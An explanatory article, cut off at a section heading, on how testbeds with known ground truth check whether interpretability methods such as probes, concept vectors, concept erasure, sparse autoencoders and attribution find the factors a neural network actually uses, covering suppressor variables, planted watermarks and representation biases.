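# Testing whether interpretability methods find the real factors behind an AI model's decisions

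## What it means to recover a decision concept, and how the answer can be known

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Training sets the weights that govern this arithmetic, often billions of them. Because engineers don't choose these weights individually, they cannot look up which aspects of an input affected the network's output. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work this out. Black-box methods need only the network's inputs and outputs, while white-box methods also use its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes an input.

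Many interpretability methods explain a model's decision in plain terms, such as that it rejected an applicant because of a low income or rated a review highly because of the food. Such explanations can be plausible but false, and for most models nobody knows the right answer to check them against. Researchers have therefore built testbeds, which are sets of models or data for which they know the right answer beforehand or can measure it directly. They call this answer the ground truth and score a method by how well its output agrees with it. This scoring requires some agreement on what counts as a right answer.

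### Defining a decision concept by intervention

A decision concept is a factor that people can name, such as food quality or work experience, and that changes a model's output when someone changes it alone. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, put this into a formula. For a concept $C$ that is either present or absent, and a classifier $f$ that takes an image $I$, the concept effect is

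$$\mathbb{E}[f(I)\mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}[f(I)\mid do(C=0)].$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is an average over images. The $do$ notation comes from causal inference and means that the experimenter sets the concept, instead of picking out images that happen to have it. Goyal and colleagues illustrate the difference with street photographs in which cars and bicycles occur together, with a correlation of 0.8. A classifier that has learned to recognise bicycles by the bicycles themselves will still answer "bicycle" more often on photographs with cars in them, but its answers will hardly change if the experimenter edits the cars out.

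A concept that raises the output for half of all inputs and lowers it equally for the other half has an average effect of zero, even though it affects the output every time. This is one reason why *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark of rewritten restaurant reviews, also defines the effect for a single input. Goyal and colleagues assume that a concept can be changed alone, with every other concept held fixed, but they concede that this fails for concepts that exclude each other. The assumption is also awkward when one concept causes another. If longer work experience leads to better references, a realistic CV with more experience also has better references. A counterfactual pair is therefore two inputs that differ in one concept and in whatever that concept influences.

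### Informative, decodable and used

People who say that a model "goes by" a concept may mean one of three things. The concept may be informative, so that knowing it helps to predict the correct answer, such as whether a borrower repaid. It may be decodable, so that someone could predict it from the model's activations. Or the model may use it, so that changing the concept changes the output, and only then is it a decision concept.

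An invented example shows how they differ. A bank's model scores applicants only on income. Let $x$ be income in standard deviations from the average, and let the score be $600 + 50x$. Richer people tend to live in richer areas, so let the affluence of the applicant's postcode be $z = 0.8x + 0.6e$, where $e$ is random variation unrelated to $x$ and with the same spread. Postcode affluence then has a correlation of 0.8 with income, and therefore with the score. The model's activations hold income. If income and postcode affluence are normally distributed, income alone correctly predicts whether an applicant's postcode is above or below average in affluence about 80% of the time.

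| | Income | Postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the score | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Accuracy of guessing "above or below average" from the activations | 100% | about 80% |
| Mean score of applicants one standard deviation above average, minus that of applicants one below | 100 points | 80 points |
| Change in one applicant's score when this factor alone moves by the same two standard deviations | 100 points | 0 points |

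The last row shows that postcode is not one of the model's reasons, though an analyst who had only the first three rows would list it as one, and rank it fairly high. The example assumes that moving house does not change what people earn. If it did, a change of postcode would affect the score through income. Postcode is also informative about repayment, as long as income helps to predict it.

Real networks can also encode information they don't use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A classifier trained on the models' activations still told past from present with about 80% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, and did no better on models whose training data had mixed tenses. Much of this information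 came from pretrained word vectors, and without them accuracy fell to little more than 60%. In a further experiment with artificial strings, the letter "c" appeared at random in half of them and had no bearing on the answer, yet its presence could be decoded well above chance. These were small networks of an older design, so the percentages may not carry over to current models, but even one such case shows that decoding information from a model doesn't prove that the model uses it.

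If a concept cannot be decoded from a model's activations, the model usually does not use it. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) explains that a model cannot act on information its activations no longer contain, so decodability is necessary for use, though not sufficient. However, *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) points out that whether a concept can be decoded depends on the kind of classifier allowed. A linear classifier may miss a concept that is stored in a curved or scattered form and still drives the output, so a failed search with a simple classifier does not show that the model doesn't use the concept.

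### The methods under test

An extraction method is any procedure that names or ranks the concepts behind a model's decisions. Six kinds recur throughout the literature on testbeds.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a concept from a model's activations. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) writes that the main weakness of this design is that the probe is trained separately from the model, and its score does not depend on the model's own task. High accuracy therefore shows that the activations correlate with the concept, but not whether the model uses that information.

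To find a concept activation vector (CAV), researchers collect activations for examples with and without a concept, and take the direction that separates the two groups. TCAV, the test usually used with CAVs, measures the share of a class's examples for which a small step in that direction would raise the score for the class. Although this test involves the model's output, it can give a high score to a concept the model does not use. Goyal and colleagues showed this with a network trained to sort pictures of single bars into horizontal and vertical. In one version of the data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. The network still learned to ignore colour. Recolouring a bar did not change its answer, so the effect of colour was zero, but TCAV gave colour an importance of 1.0, the highest possible value. When colours were balanced across the classes,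 TCAV correctly gave zero. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) accordingly classes the TCAV score as a measure of association.

Concept erasure goes further than probing by changing the activations. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a probe, deleted the direction it relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common answer. They then measured the effect on the output of BERT, a language model that predicts words. Before any erasure, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. Probes identified coarse parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) with 92% accuracy, and erasing this information cut word prediction to 62%, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%. Probes identified the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, but erasing this information made no difference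 to word prediction, or cut it by less than a point when the word to be predicted was hidden from the model. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy had no detectable relation to how much erasure reduced word prediction.

Erasure can also make a concept look important when the model never used it. In the loan model, income is the only thing in the activations that predicts postcode, so erasing postcode also erases income. Every applicant then scores 600, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that postcode was decisive. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this problem can arise even when a concept has features of its own that would suffice for a perfect probe. The probe will also put weight on correlated features if they help separate the hardest examples, so deleting its direction damages a classifier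 that never used the concept. Elazar and colleagues had foreseen part of the problem. They gave the model the erased property as a label, retrained the layers above, and checked whether performance recovered. In the loan case, this check would show that erasure had removed more than postcode, because postcode can restore only 64% of the variation in the scores. In BERT, performance recovered for most properties, but it reached only 74% for grammatical dependency labels.

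A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They don't need to name the concepts in advance, because they inspect and label the features afterwards. According to Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, the features give a compact description of the activations, but this description may not be the only one possible, and it may play no causal role in the output.

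Researchers can also use SAEs to break a probe into features. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decodability is Not Causality* for a truth probe on the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. When they removed features that had a large weight in the probe but to which the model's output was not especially sensitive, 6% of the model's true-or-false answers flipped. Removing features that ranked high on both measures flipped between 13% and 27%, depending on how many were removed, and removing random features flipped 1%. When the team chose the features on one half of the statements and tested on the other, the gap shrank to 12% for features high on both measures against 8.5% for those high only on the probe, so the two groups are less distinct than the first figures suggest. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a sharper split in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, where removing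 features exclusive to the probe flipped no predictions and removing those exclusive to the output flipped all of them, although the output's set was on average about twice as large.

Attribution gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output. Many versions use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one pixel or word changes slightly. This works perfectly on the loan model, because the gradient for postcode is zero. Results elsewhere are mixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction and that some hardly respond to changes in the model's weights. These methods also score individual pixels or words rather than concepts. A judgement about food quality may be spread over a dozen words, which someone still has to combine into a concept.

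An analyst can ask a language model which factors led to its decision without access to its internals. But the reply is another output of the same network, and a model trained on human writing may well cite income because loan officers usually do, whether or not income affected its decision.

### Where the right answer comes from

The most direct way to get an answer key is to train a model on a rule that the researchers wrote themselves. *Pando* (2026), for example, trains language models to follow small decision trees. If the training works, the rule determines the model's behaviour and exactly which factors matter, but not the internal algorithm, since networks with identical outputs can compute them in quite different ways, as Barez and colleagues stress. How the model was trained also affects how easily a method finds what the researchers put in, so a good score on such a testbed partly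 reflects the training. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compared models that showed the same planted behaviour to the same degree. By one of the methods tried, models that had acquired the behaviour by imitating another trained model were on average 2.5 times less interpretable than those trained on it directly.

When researchers write a model's weights instead of training it, they also know the algorithm it uses. Tracr, a compiler, translates short programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) sets weights by hand in an image classifier that names the most common colour among the patches in a picture. One group of units outputs 1 when a pixel's red value equals a chosen number and 0 otherwise, and other groups do the same for green and blue. The next unit adds the three outputs, subtracts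 2 and replaces any negative result with zero, so it is active only if all three match. Later layers count the matches. The researchers therefore know every relevant pixel and every step of the computation. However, training did not produce these weights, and a method that does well on such an orderly network may fail on a messier one. Zhang and colleagues therefore count failure in their setup against a method but treat success as only weak evidence for it.

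To make a counterfactual pair, a researcher changes one concept in an input, then runs both versions and records the difference in output. This requires no special model, so it works on an unaltered commercial one. Where a program generates the inputs, as with the coloured bars, the measured effect is exact. With photographs or prose, the measurement is only as good as the editing, since a review rewritten to complain about the food may also have become shorter or ruder. A pair can show that food quality moves the rating by half a star, but not how the network produces that change. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish causal relevance from causal role when they discuss interventions on a network's components, and the distinction applies to concepts too. Pairs also cannot reveal a concept that nobody thought to vary.

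Some tests of SAEs don't use a model. Researchers generate artificial activations by adding up feature directions they chose, so they know the features exactly, and then check whether the SAE recovers them. These tests have no output and therefore no decision, so they can only show whether a method finds the features that are present.

### Has the model learned the rule?

Compiled networks follow their program by construction. A trained network may get the training examples right without following the intended rule, and a method that correctly reports the network's real factors will then be penalized. Zhang and colleagues built an image dataset in which objects in the centre and objects at the edge both belonged to the intended rule. A network trained on it reached 100% accuracy while relying only on the edge objects. Zhang and colleagues relate this to what the statistician Leo Breiman called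 the Rashomon effect, in which many models can be equally accurate on the same data while drawing on different information.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) deliberately produced this ambiguity by training 270 models to classify strings of parentheses using data that fitted two rules perfectly. The counting rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires each closing parenthesis to match an earlier opening one, so it rejects ")(", which the counting rule accepts. Accuracy on the training distribution could not distinguish the models, but on new strings like this one, some followed the counting rule, others followed the nesting rule, and a few used a rough heuristic that matched neither.

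Researchers can address this by testing the model on inputs where the intended rule and its likely alternatives predict different outputs, and by varying each factor separately. For the loan model, they would hold income constant, change the postcode and check whether the score changes. These counterfactual pairs test whether the model follows the intended rule. Where the measured effects differ from that rule, the effects are the better ground truth.

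A rule can also be simpler in practice than on paper. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that the depth of a decision tree, which varies in *Pando*, did not by itself account for how hard the rule was to recover. For each planted rule of this kind, the paper computed the best accuracy that any rule based on a single input field could reach on a sample of 100 cases. This figure tracked how often automated investigators recovered the planted rule. If one field gives the right answer in 95 cases out of 100, a model that has learned only that field will look almost perfect, and so will a method that finds only that field.

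## Small networks where information and use come apart

In the loan example, postcode was informative about repayment and decodable from the model's activations, but the model did not use it. A model can also depend on an input that carries no information about the answer by itself. Small networks show both cases most clearly because researchers can design the task so that they know which inputs are informative and what a good solution needs.

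### Suppressor variables

Suppose a model has to predict a quantity $s$ from two measurements. The first is $s$ plus an unrelated disturbance $d$, and the second is the disturbance alone:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

Let $s$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let $d$ have mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. A linear model outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and its average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}[(s - w_1x_1 - w_2x_2)^2] = (1-w_1)^2 + \sigma^2(w_1+w_2)^2,$$

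because the terms that contain both $s$ and $d$ average to zero. The error disappears when $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = -1$. The best model therefore subtracts the second measurement from the first and recovers $s$ exactly.

$x_2$ is independent of $s$, so guessing $s$ from $x_2$ alone is right half the time. If $d$ is normally distributed with $\sigma = 1$, the sign of $x_1$ alone gives the right answer about 84% of the time, and using both measurements always gives the right answer. Statisticians call an input like $x_2$ a suppressor variable because a model uses it to suppress noise in another input.

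*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. A disease is equally common in men and women, but the normal level of the marker used to diagnose it differs between the sexes. A model given a patient's sex can subtract the normal level for that sex and diagnose more accurately. A clinician who learns that sex influenced the diagnosis may wrongly conclude that sex is a risk factor.

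The same paper distinguishes inputs that influence a model's output from inputs that are statistically associated with the target. In the example above, both measurements influence the output, but only $x_1$ is associated with $s$. Wilming and colleagues used association as the ground truth, so a method scores lower if it gives importance to a suppressor. They trained linear classifiers on artificial images and tested several attribution methods, including the widely used LIME, SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Most of the methods could not distinguish informative pixels from suppressors.

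Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the scores algebraically for a slightly more general case, in which both inputs contain noise and the two noises are correlated. With a correlation of 0.8, and a standard deviation of 1 for the signal and for each noise, their formulas give these values:

| Measure of importance | Informative input $x_1$ | Suppressor $x_2$ |
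|---|---|---|
| Weight in the best model, which is also its gradient | 0.78 | −0.62 |
| Rise in squared error after setting the weight to zero | 1.12 | 0.39 |
| Rise in squared error after shuffling the input's values | 2.34 | 0.78 |
| Covariance with the model's output | above 0 | 0 |

The suppressor is 80% as important as the informative input by the gradient, and about a third as important by either error measure. A common test of "faithfulness" removes the inputs that a method ranked highest and measures how much the model's performance drops. The second row shows that this test rewards a method for finding suppressors.

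Covariance with the output, known as the activation pattern, gives the suppressor no importance because the best model cancels the disturbance, which leaves the output uncorrelated with $x_2$. But this measure fails on the loan model. Postcode has a covariance of 40 with the score and income has 50, so the activation pattern would make postcode 80% as important as income, although the model ignores postcode. A measure of association avoids crediting suppressors but credits inputs that are merely correlated with the ones the model uses.

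### Shapes against a background

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, applied this kind of test to neural networks. They generated 64-by-64-pixel greyscale images containing tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from Tetris. A network has to sort the images into two classes, and the task has four versions.

| Task | What separates the two classes |
|---|---|
| Linear | A T near the top left, or an L near the bottom right, added to the background |
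| Multiplicative | The same shapes in the same places, but scaling the background's values instead of adding to them |
| Rigid | A T or an L at any position and in any of four rotations |
| XOR | Both shapes in every image, either with the same sign (both added or both subtracted) or with opposite signs |

Only the linear task has a linear solution. In the XOR task, neither shape is informative without the other.

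Each task came with three types of background. The first was random noise, independent from pixel to pixel. The second was the same noise, blurred so that neighbouring pixels had similar values. The third was a set of ImageNet photographs. Blurring creates suppressors because a background pixel beside a shape then roughly matches the background underneath the shape, and a network can subtract it to make the shape clearer.

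Clark and colleagues trained a four-layer fully connected network and a small convolutional network on every task. They also trained a single-layer linear model on the linear task. Each dataset had 40,000 images. They adjusted the strength of the shapes until average test accuracy reached at least 80%, then applied sixteen attribution methods to correctly classified test images.

The pixels of the shapes served as the answer key. In the linear and multiplicative tasks, the key covered both possible positions in every image, because a missing T is as informative as a visible L. The simplest of the three metrics is importance mass accuracy, the share of all the importance in an image that falls on pixels in the key. Another uses the earth mover's distance, which measures how far one would have to shift the importance across the image to make it match the key:

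$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\text{cost of the cheapest rearrangement}}{\text{largest distance between two pixels}}.$$

A network may need only part of a shape, so Clark and colleagues wanted metrics that penalize misplaced importance more than omissions. They reported importance mass accuracy, which does not penalize omissions at all, and precision, the fraction of the highest-ranked pixels that belong to the key.

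For comparison, they scored four "explanations" that ignore the network: random numbers, the image itself, and the outputs of the Sobel and Laplace filters, two standard edge detectors that highlight abrupt changes in brightness. With blurred backgrounds, the Laplace filter beat nearly all sixteen attribution methods on the rigid and XOR tasks. No attribution method was best throughout. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, designed partly to deal with suppressors, did well on the linear task and best of all on XOR, but worse when the shapes moved. The maps also depended heavily on the architecture, even where both networks classified well.

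The filter's success counts less against the interpretability methods than it seems to. The filter detects abrupt changes, and against a blurred background the outline of the shape is almost the only one. Clark and colleagues warn that the shapes in the rigid task stood out more than objects usually do in realistic images.

Most methods scored lower with blurred noise than with independent noise, and Clark and colleagues attribute the difference to suppressors. However, the shapes were also fainter in the blurred noise, which may explain some of the decline. Their strength fell from 0.575 to 0.375 in the rigid task and from 0.64 to 0.04 in the multiplicative task.

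### Is a suppressor a false positive?

A method that credits $x_2$ is right about what the model uses. Raising $x_2$ by one unit while holding $x_1$ fixed lowers the output by one unit, and a method that left it out would miss half of the model's formula. The answer key in *XAI-TRIS* describes the data, and researchers could write it down before training any network. Clark and colleagues did not alter background pixels to find out which ones affected each network's output. Their count of false positives therefore includes both background pixels that the network ignored and background pixels that it used to cancel noise, and only crediting the ignored pixels is an error about the model.

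One argument for the stricter key is that people act on explanations. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), someone who uses an explanation to decide what to change to get a different result may end up changing a suppressor, which has no effect on the real-world outcome. Attribution to a protected attribute such as sex is also ambiguous, because the model may only be using the attribute to remove related variation from other, informative inputs. An attribution that looks like evidence of discrimination could therefore indicate the opposite.

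Much of the disagreement goes away once people specify exactly what they are changing. In the medical model, let $d$ be 1 for men and 0 for women. A woman with the disease has $s = 1$, so her marker is 1. Her record lists her sex as 0, so the model outputs $1 - 0 = 1$. If a clerk changes only the entry for sex, the output becomes $1 - 1 = 0$ and the model misses the disease. But a man with the same disease has a marker of 2, so the model outputs $2 - 1 = 1$, the same as for the woman.

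A counterfactual pair changes a concept together with whatever it influences. Here sex influences the marker, so the pair compares the sick woman with the sick man, and the effect of sex on the output is zero. The entry for sex in the record is therefore a decision concept, but the patient's sex is not. An engineer worried about data-entry errors needs to know the effect of the entry. An auditor checking whether equally ill men and women receive the same diagnosis needs to know the effect of the patient's sex. An attribution method that works on one input at a time can measure only the effect of the entry.

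The benchmarks should count suppressors as errors when users want to learn about the disease, but not when they want to learn what the model computes. The scores in *XAI-TRIS* measure how well a method finds informative pixels, and they are a poor guide to how well it finds the pixels the model uses.

### Watermarks and salience

A later experiment avoids part of this problem by keeping the picture the same and changing what the network learned. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs, some of which carried a translucent watermark. In one training set the watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was informative. In another it appeared on half of each, and in a third it was absent. The full set contained 4,800 photographs of each animal, and the team repeated training with five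 random splits of the data and five random starting points.

They measured performance by the chance, in per cent, that a network ranks a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph:

| Watermark in training | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark on half of each | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| On half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
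| Absent | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks in the top row had learned to treat the watermark as evidence of a dog, and their performance fell by 13 points when the watermark was no longer informative. The networks in the middle row performed about equally well on all three test sets.

A good attribution method should distinguish these two groups of networks. Clark and colleagues computed the average importance of the watermark's pixels, divided by the average over the whole picture, for each test photograph with and without the watermark. They tested five methods: Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, Deconvolution and two variants of LRP. The ratio was around 1 without the watermark. Adding the watermark raised it to around 2 for every method, whichever data the network had been trained on.

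Among the networks that had seen watermarks in training, whether the test picture contained a watermark explained between 61% and 70% of the variation in this ratio, while whether the watermark had been informative during training explained only 2% or 3%. The difference between networks trained with informative and uninformative watermarks was in the expected direction and statistically significant, but anyone looking at the heat maps would have struggled to tell which networks had learned the shortcut. This weakens a well-known piece of evidence for attribution, in which Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) used LRP to expose an image classifier's reliance on a photographer's watermark. The classifier may well have relied on the watermark, but LRP might have highlighted it even if the classifier had not.

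Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods respond mostly to salience, or how strongly something stands out through its brightness or contrast. To separate the effect of brightness from that of edges, they repeated the experiment with the colour scale reversed, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. The pictures contained the same information and the networks learned equally well. But Gradient SHAP and one variant of LRP now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without a watermark, while deconvolution and the other variant of LRP still gave it more.

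This is partly because Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP multiply a gradient by the difference between a pixel's value and a reference value, which was zero here. A pixel with the value zero therefore gets no importance, however much the network depends on it. Clark and colleagues' result does not extend to every form of attribution. They did not test plain gradients, which are not multiplied by this difference, and gradient-based scores did well at finding planted rules in *Pando*.

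A companion experiment used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. When Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles, the networks learned to rely on lightness, and their score fell from 96.8 to 64.3 on data where lightness was no longer informative. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brighter pictures, regardless of what the network had learned. The fifth, deconvolution, correctly gave extra importance to darkened and brightened pictures only in the networks for which lightness had been informative.

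Suppressors also complicate the watermark result. A network trained with watermarks on half of each class may use the watermark's pixels to work out what lies underneath, in which case it is correct to assign them some importance. But suppression cannot be the main explanation, because the watermark received the highest importance in networks trained without watermarks, which could not have learned to cancel it. Adding watermarks to half of the test pictures lowered these networks' score from 89.8 to 87.1, so the unfamiliar watermark did affect their output, and it was probably correct to assign it some importance.

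The analysis also discarded the sign of each attribution and kept only its absolute value. This makes evidence for "dog" look the same as pixels that cancel each other out, so signed scores might have separated the networks better. A more direct test would compare how much the watermark changes each network's output with how much importance the attribution methods assign to it. That would show how much of the importance reflects use. Performance over a whole test set gives only indirect evidence of this. The experiments covered only standard convolutional networks, with the attribution methods at their default settings.

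### Properties that a network encodes but does not need

Probing can also produce the opposite error, finding a property that the network does not need. Ravichander and colleagues ran three experiments of the same design, including the one in which they decoded verb tense from networks trained only on past-tense sentences. For each, they started with a standard collection of 392,702 sentence pairs and kept only those in which both sentences shared a particular property. This left 69,652 pairs in the past tense, 102,452 with singular subjects and 43,178 with singular objects.

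For each of these sets, they also trained comparison networks on a random sample of the same size from the full collection, where the property did vary. They used four simple architectures, one that added up word vectors and three that read the sentence in both directions. The probe's accuracy was at most 2.7 percentage points higher on the comparison networks than on the networks that could not have needed the property, and in two of the twelve comparisons it was lower. For example, probes identified whether the subject was singular or plural with 76% to 80% accuracy on networks that had seen only singular subjects in training. The probe's training and test sentences had different key words, so it could not succeed by memorising which words were plural.

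This design shows that the property could not help the network, but not quite that the network did not use it. An uninformative input can still be useful as a suppressor, by cancelling noise in another input, but a property with the same value in every training sentence cannot do this. The more serious doubt is that a network trained only on the past tense might respond to the present tense when first given it, because nothing in its training taught it not to. Ruling this out would require changing the tense of a sentence and checking the output. The rules that sorted sentences by tense also matched existing labels 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained in the training data.

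The experiment with artificial strings is cleaner. A network read two strings of the letters "a" and "b" and had to say whether they began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a "c" somewhere after the first letter, following one of four schemes:

- at random, in half of all strings;
- in the first string of a pair whenever it began with "a";
- in any string that began with "a";
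- in both strings whenever the correct answer was yes.

The answer can be determined from "c" in the last scheme, while in the random scheme the first letter has no noise for "c" to cancel. The probe detected "c" well above chance under all four schemes, so its success could not show whether "c" was another way to get the answer or was irrelevant to it.

They then varied the size of the network and of the probe. Networks with as few as 10 units did the main task about as well as networks with up to 600, but the probe found "c" less easily in the smaller ones. Making the probe larger did not reliably raise its accuracy. This suggests that the networks held the extra information because they had spare capacity, and that a powerful probe was not computing the answer itself. Current language models are much larger, so they probably have more room for information they don't need, which would fit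 what Tiwari and colleagues found with their truth probe.

Ravichander and colleagues add that a negative result can be more informative than a positive one. If suppressing a property does not hurt a network's performance on its task, the network did not need that property. If performance drops, the result is ambiguous, for the same reason as with concept erasure. They tried to remove properties by training the network against an adversary that learned to detect them, but this did not suppress the properties completely.

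### Equal roles, unequal shares of the activations

Many methods look for the largest patterns in the activations, assuming that the features that matter most to the model also vary most. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this assumption in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* by training networks to compute several features of the same input, each with a separate output. The features are equally important because each determines exactly one output.

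In their basic experiment, the input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one of them, $A$. The hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd:

$$f_{\text{easy}} = A, \qquad f_{\text{hard}} = (W + X + Y + Z) \bmod 2.$$

The other inputs were noise. A network with four layers learned both features perfectly, as measured on inputs it had not seen in training. The researchers then looked at the layer just before the outputs and calculated how much of its variance each feature explained. If $\phi(I)$ is the list of activations for input $I$, with the average subtracted, and $\hat\phi_f(I)$ is the best linear prediction of it from the feature alone, the share is

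$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\phi(I) - \hat\phi_f(I)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\phi(I)\|^2}.$$

A follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature about 5%.

Two features can affect a network's output equally even when one accounts for far more of the variance in its activations, because a later layer can make up for a small signal with a large weight. Suppose one unit's activation is $+10$ or $-10$, depending on the easy feature, and another's is $+1$ or $-1$, depending on the hard one. If the output weights are 0.1 for the first unit and 1 for the second, both features have the same effect on the output, but the easy one accounts for 99% of the variance across the two units.

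Lampinen and colleagues tested whether the network used the patterns they had found. For each feature, they computed a direction, the difference between the average activations with and without the feature, and added multiples of it to the activations. Adding the easy feature's direction reversed the network's answers about that feature on every test input and left its answers about the hard feature unchanged. The hard feature's direction worked the same way, except that very large shifts also disturbed the easy answers. A much smaller shift was enough to reverse the hard answers. Ranking the features by the effect of a fixed-size shift would therefore put the hard feature first, even though it ranks far behind by variance.

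Learning order explains part of the imbalance. Networks learn the easy feature almost at once, and its share keeps growing long after they have learned it, particularly while they are learning the hard one. When the researchers trained a network on the hard feature first, the imbalance shrank but did not disappear.

Networks can also compute the hard feature, whether a sum is odd, through several different sets of intermediate steps, and each set leaves a different trace in the activations. Lampinen and colleagues therefore measured the variance explained by all combinations of the four inputs, instead of just the final odd-or-even result. This removed the gap, and sometimes slightly reversed it, in networks that had learned the hard feature first, but a large gap remained in networks that had learned both features together. Researchers can only make this correction if they already know which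 inputs the feature depends on.

Factors besides complexity affect how much variance a feature takes up. A feature present in 10% of the training examples took up less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%, although the network had learned both perfectly. In transformers that output several features one after another, those output earlier tended to take up more variance. Near the output of transformers trained on English sentences, the identity of a noun explained far more variance than whether it was singular or plural, probably because there are many nouns but only two grammatical numbers. If this pattern holds, a concept like "which city" would explain more variance than a yes-or-no concept like "has a criminal record", even if both mattered equally to the decision.

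The direction of these biases varies, so researchers cannot simply correct for them. Ordinary convolutional networks favoured colour over shape, as expected, because colour is easier to learn. ResNets, convolutional networks whose layers also pass their input straight on, favoured shape when the picture contained one object, but colour and texture when it contained three. In the simple networks, combining the Adam optimizer with moderate dropout, which switches off random units during training, produced a slight bias towards the hard feature.

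One may object that the two features were never equal, because an odd-or-even sum takes more computation than copying a single input, and the two play the same role only in the last step. Lampinen and colleagues accept in the 2025 paper that this makes the word "bias" open to question, and that the imbalance affects, among other things, how large a disturbance it takes to change the output. They reply that analysts will still be misled if they treat variance as a measure of importance.

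Variance and influence may go together in realistic decisions, where several concepts can affect a single output. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study of a ResNet trained on ImageNet (Fel and colleagues, 2024), in which simpler features tended to be more important to the network's decisions, though complex ones still played a part. An experiment by Lampinen and colleagues suggests how this could happen. They trained new classifiers on the activations of a finished network, using a label that the easy and the hard feature predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. A large share of variance can thus lead to greater influence on a model trained on top of the network. This is a reason to expect some correlation between variance and influence in such models, but the correlation isn't strong enough to rank concepts' influence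 by their variance.

### Consequences for ranking concepts

Ranking features by decodability and by variance can give different results for the same layer. In the network with the easy and the hard feature, a linear probe on the last layer before the outputs could identify both perfectly, because the network's own final step is linear. The two features would therefore be equal in decodability but differ by a factor of ten in variance. The decodability ranking is correct in this case, but only by luck. Lampinen and colleagues found that a linear classifier could identify the easy feature with at least 98% accuracy even in an untrained network. Much of what a probe finds may have passed through from the input, so its score means little without the score on an untrained network for comparison.

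Principal component analysis, a standard way to simplify activations, keeps the directions in which they vary most, so it can discard others that the network uses. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two directions, their network still identified the easy feature perfectly but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four directions to improve on that. A plot of the top two would suggest that the network computes only the easy feature.

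SAEs carry a similar risk because their training rewards reproducing the activations with low squared error. Given the shares above, an SAE that captured 90% of the variance could omit the hard feature entirely, and with it everything that determines one of the network's two outputs. Scores that rate an image classifier's concepts by how much variance they explain have the same problem. Giving every direction equal weight would not solve it, because most directions are noise, and only two in this network can affect its outputs.

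Changing the activations and watching the output is a better test of use than either ranking, but it can only confirm or reject the candidates it is given. If those candidates come from a probe or from the directions of greatest variance, a concept that both miss will never be tested. Lampinen and colleagues add that a strong intervention on one feature can mask the effects of the others, so that it looks like the only cause. As an extreme case, they point to homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing with encrypted data without decrypting it. It is too slow for most practical purposes, and trained networks are unlikely to resemble it closely, but it proves that a system can use information that no simple probe could find.

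Their proposed remedy is to start with behaviour. In the small network, an analyst who had found only the easy feature would see that it did not explain one of the two outputs, and would know to keep looking. This works because the network has only two outputs and the analyst can list everything it does. For a model that reads free text, the analyst must first decide which changes to the input are worth trying.

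## Image classifiers with planted artefacts

An analyst could check the small networks' inputs and outputs one by one. Image classifiers have far too many for that, but researchers can still try to train one to use a factor they know about. They choose an artefact with no real connection to the task, such as a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, and add it to some or all of the training images of one class. If the classifier comes to rely on the artefact, the researchers know one of its decision concepts and can check whether an extraction method finds it.

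### Planting a shortcut and confirming it

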